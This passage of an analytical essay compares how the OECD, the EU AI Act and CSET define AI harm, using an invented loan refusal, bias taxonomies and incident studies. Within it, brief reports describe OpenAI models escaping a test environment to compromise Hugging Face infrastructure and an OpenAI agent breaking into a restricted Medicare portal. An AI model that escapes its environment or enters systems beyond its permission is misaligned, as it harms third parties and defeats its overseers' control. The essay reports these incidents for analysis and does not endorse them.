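In all four, somebody acts on the output before the harm occurs, so the clerk who confirmed Ana's refusal does not break the causal chain. However, the Commission would exclude harm that results from users' unexpected errors, or from uses that are neither intended nor reasonably foreseeable.

The class of rights differs from the rest of the list because a right can be breached without causing a loss, and vice versa. If the bank refuses Ana's loan on sound grounds, she goes without the flat, but the bank may have breached none of her rights. If the model penalised her for her postcode when her debts alone would have put her over the cut-off, the bank may have broken the law even though she would have lost the loan anyway. Feinberg's account of harm for the criminal law required both a setback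 and a wrong, whereas a breach is enough under the OECD's definition and the AI Act.

The Act does not require the breach to be serious, so on a literal reading a provider would have to report every breach. The European Commission reads the clause narrowly, as covering only breaches that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". It argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The concern is fair, but under this reading, the first few cases in which a discriminatory system turns someone away may not trigger a report. Somebody has to notice a pattern, which is hard for a single applicant because she sees only her own result.

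### Four elements and a direct link

Hoffmann and Frase count something as an AI harm only if there is an entity, a harm, an AI system and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The entity can be a person, a group, a company, a place or the natural environment. The harm can be an "event", which definitely happened, or an "issue", which did not happen but reasonably could have.

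One example is a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car runs the light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, which the framework classifies as a kind of issue. If the crossing is empty, it is an issue but not a near miss. The fault is a lasting condition, present even on night drives when it has no effect. "AI harm" in this framework includes cases in which nobody got hurt, which the OECD would call hazards.

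Hoffmann and Frase also divide harms into tangible and intangible. Tangible harms, such as injury, financial loss and property damage, are material, so a third party can verify them. Intangible harms include discrimination, invasions of privacy and damage to democratic norms. The division reflects how easily people can agree that a harm occurred, not how much it matters. CSET's annotators identified deaths most consistently and often disagreed about intangible harms. In 2020, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football club kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and failed to broadcast the match. Some readers would call that a disappointment and others emotional distress. CSET stopped trying to separate events from issues for intangible harms when it applied the framework to one of the databases.

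A direct link requires a clear chain of events from the AI's own functioning to the harm. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as an AI harm, since the AI had no part in the crash. They do count a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2018, because the model in a self-driving Uber was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians. It is less clear whether the Delhi crash counts under the OECD's definition. If the system includes the procedures for operating the train, the failure to apply the brakes was part of its use.

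### Four hard cases

The definitions can be compared on four invented cases. In the near miss, a system that ranks emergency calls puts a man with a heart attack at the back of the queue, but a dispatcher happens to overhear the call and sends an ambulance in time. In the biased score, Ana's bank lowers her neighbour Ben's score because of his postcode, but his income is so high that he gets the same loan, on the same terms, as he would have without the reduction. In the slow effect, a news feed gradually makes the people of a town trust one another less, and nobody can name a victim. In the fourth case, the bank refuses Ana a loan, and we assume that the model overstated her risk and a correct score would have got her the loan.

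| | OECD | AI Act, with the draft guidance | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Serious hazard | Not a serious incident | AI harm (near miss) |
| Biased score, same decision | Incident if it breaches a law protecting rights; otherwise a hazard | Not a serious incident, unless part of a large-scale breach | Intangible harm, if the postcode stands in for a protected trait |
| Slow social effect | Incident, if someone can show the cause | Not a serious incident | Intangible harm, if someone can show a direct link |
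| Ana's refusal | Incident, if missing out on a loan is a financial harm | Not a serious incident on its own | Tangible harm (financial loss) |

The definitions treat the near miss differently because they serve different purposes. Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems meant for learning from those meant for holding companies to account. They found that few systems in other industries do both well, since firms are reluctant to volunteer information that could lead to a fine. The European Commission wants Article 73 both to give early warning and to establish accountability. Reports of near misses would help give early warning, since the heart attack patient's narrow escape reveals the same fault as his death would have. However, Article 73 does not require the provider to report his case.

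Ben has lost nothing, so on a comparative account of harm the biased score did not harm him. His case can still fall under the OECD's rights class and CSET's category of differential treatment. CSET's category requires a protected trait, such as ethnic origin, and a postcode is not one. But Hoffmann and Frase accept indirect evidence of group membership. For example, they count Google showing more advertisements for criminal-record checks on searches for names associated with Black people as differential treatment. Ben's case could matter under the AI Act as one of many. Even then, a regulator would have to decide whether unequal scores breach the law when every applicant gets the right decision. The Commission's examples for credit scoring all involve people who were turned away.

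Whether the feed's slow effect counts as harm depends partly on whether a definition requires an identifiable victim. The OECD's does not, as it includes harm to communities, and Perset and Aranda list societal division among the possible effects of AI. CSET requires an identifiable entity for tangible harms, but for intangible harms it requires only a "characterizable" one, such as a group with a shared trait or experience. "Residents who use the feed" would probably qualify. The AI Act's list leaves out communities, and Article 73 would not apply to the feed at all because Annex III does not class news feeds as high-risk. The Act has a separate term, "widespread infringement", for breaches that harm collective interests across several member states, and the Commission gives public health and democratic institutions as examples of such interests. But the Commission's view is that a provider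 has to report a widespread infringement under Article 73 only if it is also a serious incident.

Even when a definition of harm includes the feed, it is hard to prove that the feed caused the distrust, because someone would have to know how the town would have developed without it. If towns with and without the feed were otherwise alike and their residents did not influence one another much, comparing the towns might show the feed's average effect, but not which residents it had changed. An average may be enough for a regulator deciding whether to restrict news feeds, but it is little help to a resident who wants compensation.

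The Commission gives a wrongly refused loan, like Ana's, as an example of indirect causation, but the example doesn't show that the provider must report it. An indirect cause still has to lead to one of the harms on the Act's list. In Ana's case, nobody died and no infrastructure failed. The draft treats harm to property as damage that makes something unfit for its purpose, which hardly applies to a loan she never received. That leaves harm to rights, and one refusal is not large-scale enough to count.

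Banks have a further exemption. Under *Article 73*, providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules have to report only breaches of rights, and the Commission's draft extends this to financial firms. In the draft's example, they would still have to report a model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. If Ana's postcode raised her score, her refusal might be part of such a pattern.

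Under CSET's rules for the database, financial loss includes being unable to get something monetary, so the bank's refusal counts even though Ana never had the money. It is harder to say whether the bank used AI, because the rules exclude statistical and rule-based formulas. Hoffmann and Frase therefore leave out a kidney-function formula with a race multiplier that led doctors to underestimate the risk to Black patients for decades. Some people would call a four-parameter credit formula fitted to old loans machine learning and others would call it statistics, so Ana's loss of the flat could be counted as an AI harm or left out.

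### What the causal tests compare

The European Commission treats an incident or malfunction as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or probably would not have occurred, without it. Under this "but for" test, the default comparison is with the same system without the fault. In Ana's case, that means asking what the bank would have done with a correct score. If a correct score had also put her over the cut-off, the error would not have caused her loss.

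Hoffmann and Frase ask whether the harm would have happened if the system had not been involved "or behaved in a different way". These two comparisons can give different answers. Without the system, a human underwriter would have decided Ana's application and, on the invented figures used earlier, would have refused it seven times out of ten. If the system had behaved differently, by accepting her, she would have got the loan. Every automated refusal that the bank acts on, correct or faulty, passes this second test. That fits Hoffmann and Frase's view that a system can do harm while working as intended, but it means that the direct link cannot distinguish a faulty refusal from a correct one.

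Perset and Aranda do not give a test for "directly or indirectly leads to". Their phrase "development, use or malfunction" allows at least three comparisons: with a world where nobody built the system, one where nobody used it, and one where it worked properly. Two countries could adopt the OECD's definition word for word and still classify Ana's refusal differently.

The Commission's phrase "in its concrete form" may help with reserve causes, as when a bank with two faulty checks excuses each by pointing to the other. The particular refusal the model produced that day would not have happened without the model's error. But if the phrase is read too literally, almost anything becomes a cause. If a software fault made the bank send a justified refusal on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, the refusal in its concrete form would not have occurred without the fault, even though the applicant would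 have been refused the loan anyway.

### When a provider must report

Under *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident immediately after it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, a suspected link is enough and the limit is 10 days. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and for widespread infringements. A provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

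The provider must then investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission gives software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as examples of such changes. Deployers must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, which means within 24 hours according to the draft.

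The Act required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the amendment of July 2026, reports that the Commission had not published a final version, and none appears to have followed by early December 2026.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that the amendment did not postpone Article 73, so the reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply to credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. On the most natural reading, the reporting duty has no practical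 effect for these systems until then. A scoring system on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the Act's high-risk regime only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. If the vendor sold Ana's bank its model in 2026 and nobody changes its design significantly, Article 73 may never apply to it.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a related duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

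For high-risk systems, the 15-day limit gives less protection than it seems to against a provider that is slow to establish a cause, because causation is already part of the definition of a serious incident. A bank that knows it refused Ana, but not that the model's error was the reason, can say that it was not yet aware of any incident. Ana has no access to the model, so she cannot establish the cause herself. The provider may have trouble too. One reason the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives for the Act is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged.

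## Kinds of harm and where in a system's life they begin

What harm an AI system caused and what went wrong in the system are separate questions. The same error in a set of records could lead to one person being denied treatment and another being denied a loan. One kind of harm can also have several origins. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars whose software detects light-skinned pedestrians more reliably than dark-skinned ones. The developers may have collected a skewed set of images, skewed it while preparing the data, trained the model towards an unsuitable target, or judged it by a measure that ignored the difference. After a crash, the victim's injuries would not show which of these happened.

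Lists of AI harms often mix harms that people suffer, such as discrimination, with ways of causing harm, such as malicious use. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, find that such lists roughly agree on seven headings, including discrimination, socioeconomic harms and malicious uses. If a fraudster clones a voice to empty a pensioner's account, the case fits under both "malicious uses" and "socioeconomic harms", so the count under each heading depends on which one the person counting chooses.

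### Nine kinds of harm

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude causes from their taxonomy, *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. More than 25 volunteers worked from the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of over 1,500 AI incidents and issues, and tested drafts by labelling 39 of the incidents. The taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms.

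| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Identity theft, loss of copyright |
| Physical | Bodily injury, loss of life, property damage |
| Psychological | Addiction, trauma, over-reliance |
| Reputational | Defamation, loss of trust |
| Financial and business | Loss of earnings, loss of an opportunity, loss of confidentiality |
| Human rights and civil liberties | Discrimination, loss of privacy, loss of due process |
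| Societal and cultural | Damage to public health, spread of false information |
| Political and economic | Manipulation of political beliefs, damage to political institutions |
| Environmental | Direct or indirect damage to the environment |

A single incident can involve several harms. When the bank turned Ana down, she lost an opportunity, and if it did so because of her ethnic origin, it also discriminated against her. Annotators mark a harm as "actual" if public reports explicitly state that it occurred, and as "potential" if the reports suggest that it is reasonably likely. The label therefore depends on what a journalist or a court wrote, and is a weaker test than the official definitions, which count an event as an incident only if harm occurred.

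The taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues still lists a few causes as harms. It counts over-reliance as a psychological harm, for example, but over-reliance matters mostly because it leads to other harms, as when a doctor trusts a wrong reading and misses a tumour. They left a classification of causes to future work because it would require more interpretation. Nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy when they published it.

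Kennedy and Vargas Campos object instead that general categories change meaning from one sector to another. Schools tolerate more surveillance by people in authority than the rest of society does, but they also value a pupil's freedom to make mistakes safely. Everyone expects software to show a pupil's wrong answers to her teacher, but showing them to her classmates could humiliate her. The category "loss of privacy" does not distinguish these cases. Kennedy and Vargas Campos want the people in each sector to rework the categories, which seems sensible for schools but would make figures from different sectors harder to compare.

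### Goods withheld and groups demeaned

A simpler division, which applies across the nine types, is between allocative and representational harms. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource from someone, and a representational harm occurs when it stigmatises or stereotypes a group. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the example of a search engine that showed advertisements for criminal-record checks more often for names associated with Black people. The advertisements cause allocative harm if they lead to discrimination against loan applicants, and representational harm even if they do not, because they spread a stereotype.

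Allocative harms get more attention, partly because people can measure them. They also fit comparative definitions of harm better, because one can ask whether a particular applicant would have got the loan without the advertisement. A stereotype often involves no single decision that one can imagine removing, and the loss is spread over everyone in the group, including people who never saw the page.

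### Seven sources of harm

For origins, the most useful scheme is the 2021 version of Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), which treats the making and use of a model as a chain of steps. Let X be the qualities that matter about people and Y the outcome of interest, such as whether someone can afford a loan. A sampling step, s, picks the people who enter the data. Two measuring steps, r and t, replace X and Y with things that somebody can record, X′ and Y′. Training produces a function f that predicts Y′ from X′, and an evaluation step, k, computes how well f performs. In use, a last step, h, combines the model's output for a new person x with any other information z to produce a decision:

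d = h(f(x), z)

In Ana's case, h includes both the cut-off and the clerk. Harm can enter at any step, or before the first one. Suresh and Guttag call these sources of harm "biases", though they admit that the word already has too many meanings.

| Source | Where it enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world, before anyone collects data | Models that learn word meanings from large bodies of text associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
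| Representation bias | The choice of population, or s | About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, come from the United States and 1 per cent from China; models trained on it are worse at recognising a bridegroom in a picture from Pakistan or India |
| Measurement bias | r or t | Software that predicts reoffending uses arrests to stand for crime, although police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely |
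| Aggregation bias | One f for groups that differ | General language tools misread posts by gang-involved young people in Chicago, where an aggressive phrase may be a local rapper's lyric |
| Learning bias | The way training optimises f | A training method that protects privacy also weakens the influence of under-represented groups, so the model serves them worse |
| Evaluation bias | k, or the test data | Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4 and 4.4 per cent of two common sets of test faces, so tests did not reveal how badly commercial software performed on them |
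| Deployment bias | h | Courts use a score meant to predict future crime to help set the length of a sentence |

Identifying the step where a harm begins matters because a remedy aimed at the wrong step can fail. Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. The model improves when she adds records of more women who had heart attacks, because the problem was in how the data was sampled (s). Her colleague has a model that rates job applicants and marks women down. He also adds more women to his data, but nothing changes. His model learned from ratings that people had given, so the problem was in how applicants were assessed (t), and the new records carried the same prejudice.

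Historical bias is harder to correct because the data may be accurate. In 2018, women ran 5 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. Google increased the proportion of women in its image search results for "CEO". A better sample would not settle whether search results should match the existing proportion, because that is a question about values.

The sources can combine, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge. They also don't correspond exactly to design, development and use. Measurement bias, for example, appears in the data but often begins when somebody decides what the system should predict.

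### Design: a health system that predicted cost

The best-known case of that kind comes from the United States, where hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The industry estimated that these algorithms covered about 200 million people a year. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues published a study of one such algorithm, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, in *Science*.

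The data covered 6,079 patients at a large teaching hospital who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as White. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th percentile to consider the programme for them.

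The designers chose to define "risk" as the patient's medical costs in the following year. The choice is understandable, since every insurance claim records a cost and sick people generally cost more to treat. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than White patients. Though no healthier, they had received less care, for reasons that include poverty, difficulty getting to a doctor and distrust of the health system.

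The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, but it did not measure illness equally well. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and his colleagues then simulated a rule that gave the places of healthier White patients above the threshold to sicker Black patients below it until no more such swaps were possible. In the simulation, the Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

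The default in this simulation is a programme that ranks people by how ill they are. Compared with that default, the algorithm harmed many Black patients by keeping them out. The simulation does not show whether they were worse off than if their doctors had chosen without any algorithm.

The researchers found the fault by grouping patients by score and comparing how ill the Black and White patients in each group were. They could do this because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' health records, a combination that outsiders rarely get. Examining one patient could not have revealed the fault, because a low score for a woman with five chronic conditions would probably have been a fair forecast of her costs. The obvious test, comparing predicted with actual costs, would have made the algorithm look sound.

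The researchers also tested the explanation by changing the target. When they trained a model on the hospital's data to predict cost, 14.1 per cent of its highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7 per cent when they trained it to predict the number of active chronic conditions. The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A target that combined cost with health reduced this excess by 84 per cent. This is strong evidence that the fault lay in the choice of target. Unequal access to care was the historical bias behind the fault, but the designers could have chosen a target that did not reproduce that bias.

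### Development: labelling, training and testing

Harm can begin with data labelling even when a system has a good target. Developers often pay people to label examples, and the labels can contain the labellers' prejudices, as in the job applicants' ratings. The work can also harm the labellers. Abercrombie and colleagues mention large technology companies that exploit gig workers to classify content, some of it harmful. Such work can harm people even if they never encounter the finished system and nobody ever uses it.

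Training usually minimises an average error, so a model can improve overall while getting worse for a small group. Evaluation may miss this if it also uses an average. Suppose dark-skinned women make up 7.4 per cent of a set of test faces, and a model errs on 30 per cent of them but on only 1 per cent of everyone else. Its overall error is 0.074 × 0.30 + 0.926 × 0.01, or about 3 per cent. A developer could correctly report 97 per cent accuracy without noticing the high error rate for dark-skinned women.

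Testing can also hurt outsiders directly. The Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was a test car on a public road. In a more recent example, on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a system that takes actions such as visiting websites instead of only producing text) entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public healthcare scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's finding that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

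The OpenAI agent's breach of a government health portal arose in development. OpenAI's statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), places the episode "during internal training and evaluation". Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal purposes only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) cites officials who said that the agent was carrying out a health research task, which sounds like ordinary use, but the model had no customers, and the agency whose portal it entered was neither its deployer nor its user.

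The breach resulted partly from the model's behaviour and partly from OpenAI's choice to train it in conditions where it could reach real government websites without those safeguards. People, rather than software, were responsible for the failure that followed. OpenAI discovered the access in August and reported it in September through a general email address, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). By then twelve weeks had passed. *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company conceded in October that it had botched its handling of the incident.

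In Abercrombie and colleagues' terms, the harm was a loss of confidentiality and trust. But they define harm as damage that results from the "use" of a system, which, read strictly, excludes a model still in training. The OECD's definition of an incident covers such a model because it includes development.

### Use: new settings, reliance and misuse

Some faults appear only after release, even if nobody changes the model. Suresh and Guttag point out that data collected in Boston may not suit Indianapolis, or Boston itself thirty years later. Schnitzer and colleagues classify such drift over time as a hazard of the operating phase. For example, a credit model trained on data from years of low interest rates may assess borrowers inaccurately once rates rise, even if it was accurate when the bank bought it.

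*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of reported incidents, describes three cases involving children that show how much can depend on the people around a model.

- In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates from ordinary photographs. The girls had never used the app, so no control on what its users may see could have protected them.
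- A 14-year-old boy formed a relationship over several months with a chatbot character on Character.AI, and died by suicide. Jiao and colleagues attribute the case to over-reliance or misleadingly human-like design. They point out that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety limit.
- In 2025, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The model's mistake was an ordinary one. The school had no step at which a person confirmed the alarm before an armed response.

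Agents remove some of the people who might catch a mistake. A clerk who reviews a score is part of h, at least in principle, but an agent that acts on its own output carries out h itself, and a wrong prediction can become a wrong action within seconds. The fault may also begin in a different phase from the action. If a customer's agent broke into a portal as OpenAI's did, the break-in would happen in use, but the fault might have begun in training.

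### Language models by phase

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models. They sort the harms into five groups, according to the stage at which each is supposed to originate:

- Pre-deployment: leaks of personal data that a model memorised in training, environmental costs and exploitative labelling work.
- Direct output: bias, toxic text, misleading content and hallucinations, which are fluent statements without support in the model's input, its sources or the world.
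- Misuse: propaganda, fraud and attempts to extract training data.
- Societal: changes to labour markets and democratic debate.
- Downstream application: clinical errors, biased decisions and damage to institutions where the model's output displaces professional judgement.

The scheme covers harms that Suresh and Guttag's leaves out, notably those to workers and the environment. But only some of its groups are phases. "Direct output" describes where a harm becomes visible, and "societal" describes its scale. Hallucination, for example, is hard to place in one group. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a model calibrated to its training data must hallucinate at some minimum rate, which depends on the share of facts that appear only once in that data. This places the origin in development, but if a lawyer puts an invented precedent into a court filing, the harm belongs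 to the downstream group. Chaturvedi and colleagues accept that the groups depend on one another, and argue that accountability therefore has to cover the whole life of a system. That seems right, but an investigator who finds a harm in the "direct output" group still has to work out what caused the output.

### What incident collections show and miss

In October 2026, Jiao and colleagues published the largest recent attempt to find out which phase causes most harm in practice to people under 18. They collected 1,331 public reports of events in which an AI system harmed someone in this age group or credibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The researchers assigned each incident one primary failure, the one closest to the harm.

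| Group of failures | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, governance and reliance | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Errors of the model | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of personal data | 59 | 4% |

The largest categories of harm to the individual child were dignity and identity (475 incidents) and psychological harm (409), followed by autonomy (135) and physical harm (85). Sexualisation accounted for 316 of the dignity and identity incidents. In 112 incidents, the reports contained too little information to assign an individual harm.

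Jiao and colleagues conclude that harm to children comes mostly from how people deploy and misuse systems, and that tests of the model alone will miss it. They are cautious about the figures because two coders working separately agreed only moderately on the type of failure (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.80 is the usual threshold for firm conclusions). I am less worried about the totals for the table's broad groups. The coders disagreed most about whether a system had violated the norms of its setting or broken a rule, and about whether a use was improper or malicious. The two options in each pair belong to the same group, so choosing the other one would not change the totals.

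The coding rule is a bigger problem, because researchers who record the failure closest to the harm will tend to record failures in use, which comes last. They coded the Almendralejo case as malicious use and mentioned the unrestricted app only as a contributing factor, although someone had designed and released it. The most common single failure, "violation of contextual norms" (398 incidents), describes what was wrong with the result more than how it came about. For example, Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. If Snap had not tested the chatbot on conversations with young users, the fault would have begun in development. The study is good evidence that failures in deployment and misuse are common in reported cases, but it does not show that design and development matter less.

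The three collections rely mainly on English-language news, court cases and regulators' reports, which favour sudden, shocking events over slow ones such as growing dependence on a chatbot. No child's own account appears among these sources. One product can generate many reports, and nobody knows how many children used these systems without harm, so the counts can't be used as rates of harm. Reported incidents increased sharply after 2022, but wider use and closer attention from journalists would both increase reporting.

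Information about causes is even weaker. News reports seldom contain technical details, and Jiao and colleagues did not record who had developed or deployed each system. They present their links between failures and harms only as associations. Abercrombie and colleagues observe that companies have little reason to provide the missing information. The Medicare breach became public only after the Australian prime minister disclosed it.

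The health-risk algorithm might never have entered such a collection without the research by Obermeyer and his colleagues. No patient knew that she would have received a place if the algorithm had predicted a different target, so newspapers had no event to report. Most loan refusals also give newspapers no event to report.

### What could have gone wrong with Ana's loan

Any of the following faults could have led to Ana's refusal, or allowed it to go unnoticed.

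| Phase | Possible fault | Consequence for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The vendor chose "missed three payments within two years" as its target | The model treats people who pay late but can afford their loans as bad risks, and she resembles them |
| Design | The vendor included postcode as an input | Her address raises her estimated risk |
| Development | Past lenders charged people in her neighbourhood higher interest, so more of them failed to repay | The model learned that the neighbourhood is risky |
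| Development | The bank's own records include few people in her line of work | The bank's adjustment made the estimate less reliable for her |
| Development | One formula covers every occupation | A short time in the current job counts against her, although it is normal in her trade |
| Development | The vendor tested only overall accuracy | Nobody noticed that the model was often wrong about people like her |
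| Use | The vendor built the model for credit cards and the bank uses it for home loans | Her score answers a different question |
| Use | Wages or interest rates have changed since training | The estimate is out of date |
| Use | A data source lists one of her debts twice | A sound model receives a false figure |
| Use | The bank set the cut-off lower than its losses justify | It refuses her at a risk it could afford |
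| Use | The clerk confirms every refusal without checking it | An obvious mistake goes through |

She would have received the same letter whether one of these explanations was true, several were, or none was, since a system without faults could also have refused her.

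## Why opacity makes a harm hard to trace

To trace the harm to Ana, somebody has to establish which system caused it, which part of that system, and whose act or omission lay behind it. When nobody manages this, people tend to blame opacity. A system is opaque to someone who cannot find out how it reached its output. The argument from opacity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To say that an AI system harmed someone is to say what would have happened otherwise.
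2. Knowing what would have happened otherwise requires knowing how the system's output would have changed.
3. Opacity hides how the output would have changed.
4. Therefore, opacity prevents people from tracing the harm.

The conclusion is too general. Each premise has exceptions, and a harm is often hard to trace for reasons other than the model's complexity.

### Harm without a comparison

The formal definitions of harm discussed earlier compare what happened to a person with an alternative, but some findings of discrimination do not make that comparison. Researchers usually try to estimate the effect of race on a decision. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) argue that this misses bias in decisions that formally ignore race, so they measure unjustified disparities instead. Their approach would flag an employer who favours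 members of one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the employer intended and whether or not anybody considered group membership.

For a lender, the equivalent would be to compare how often the bank refuses applicants from different groups who are equally likely to repay. A regulator could do that without seeing the model, using the bank's decisions and a good estimate of each applicant's risk, though such estimates are hard to get for applicants the bank turned away. Ana would also learn little about her own case from a disparity, since it would not show that she would have got the loan. So the first premise is sound for her loss, but not for every wrong a regulator might pursue.

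### Comparisons that leave out the model

Ana measures her loss against an alternative, called the default, and the choice of default determines whether she needs to know how the output would have changed. If the default is a granted loan, she only has to show how she would have fared with the loan. If the default is a human underwriter's decision, the best evidence is how underwriters treat applications like hers, which could be tested by giving her file to several of them. The model's behaviour matters when the default is the same system without the fault, which is the comparison in the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents.

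An investigator needs to know more than what the AI system produced. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals review individual AI failures much as surgeons review deaths and complications, and it rejects the choice between blaming the tool and blaming the clinician. One of its five illustrative cases involves methotrexate, a drug that can do severe harm if a weekly dose is confused with a daily one. The tool has an incomplete medication history and information from a pill bottle suggesting a daily dose, which it accepts. The patient is harmed only if the clinician accepts it too. To trace that harm, reviewers would have to know what the clinician would have done with a correct recommendation, which they could not learn by studying the model.

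Two clinicians who classified the five cases separately agreed on all 20 classifications. This is weak evidence that the method works, because the clinicians' initials match those of two of the paper's authors and the cases did not come from a hospital's own reviews. The point about the clinician's part does not depend on this evidence, and it also applies to Ana's clerk, who could have overruled the score.

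### Kinds of opacity

Whether opacity hides how the output would have changed depends on what makes the system opaque, and to whom. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, lack of technical knowledge, and opacity that arises from machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they work. If the vendor refuses to disclose its formula, Ana faces secrecy. If it sends her the formula but she lacks the expertise to read it, a statistician could help her. If the model is a large neural network, even the statistician may not be able to help.

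Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity by how far the ignorance extends. Under shallow opacity, the affected person does not know how the system reached its output, but the institution that uses it could find out. Under standard opacity, the experts do not know either, even after research. Deep opacity is the kind that nobody could remove, however expert or careful. His examples of it concern data, such as whether an anonymous set of records could reveal someone's identity, which depends on methods not yet invented and on other records that somebody might one day combine with the set.

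| Kind of opacity | From whom it hides the answer | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy; much the same as shallow opacity | Ana, but not the vendor | She cannot find out how the output would have changed |
| Lack of expertise | Ana, until someone helps her | The same, for as long as she has no help |
| Complexity; much the same as standard opacity | Everyone, including the vendor's engineers | Nobody can follow the steps inside the model |
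| Deep opacity | Everyone, permanently | Nobody could have foreseen certain harms |

None of these kinds of opacity supports the first two premises, which would be no more or less true if anyone could read the model. Secrecy and lack of expertise support the third premise, but only for some people. Deep opacity does not support it, because it concerns what might happen in future, not what caused a past decision. Only complexity could make the third premise true for everyone. But someone who cannot follow a model's steps may still know how its output would have changed if something had been different.

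### Rerunning the system

An investigator can change an input and run the system again to see how the result changes. Suppose the model put Ana's risk at 20 per cent, the bank's cut-off was 15 per cent, and a data source had listed a debt of €10,000 twice. The bank deletes the duplicate and reruns the application. In the simple credit formula used earlier, each €10,000 of debt multiplies the odds that a borrower fails to repay by about 1.65. Ana's odds therefore fall from 0.25 (20 to 80) to about 0.15 (0.25 / 1.65), which is a risk of 13 per cent. With a correct record, she would have been under the cut-off.

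The bank can discover this without knowing the formula. It could run the same test on a network with a billion parameters, and the new score would be just as informative. Software can be easier to investigate than a person in this respect, because a loan officer cannot forget Ana's first application before reading the corrected one. The officer also may not know, or may not admit, what swayed her.

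This is a strong objection, and it defeats the third premise wherever someone can carry out the rerun properly. That condition often fails.

The most obvious problem is that Ana cannot run the bank's system, and the bank has little reason to run it for her if the result might show that the bank made a mistake. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) states that outsiders need the provider's cooperation to get anything beyond inputs and outputs, and that no standard procedure exists for requesting it.

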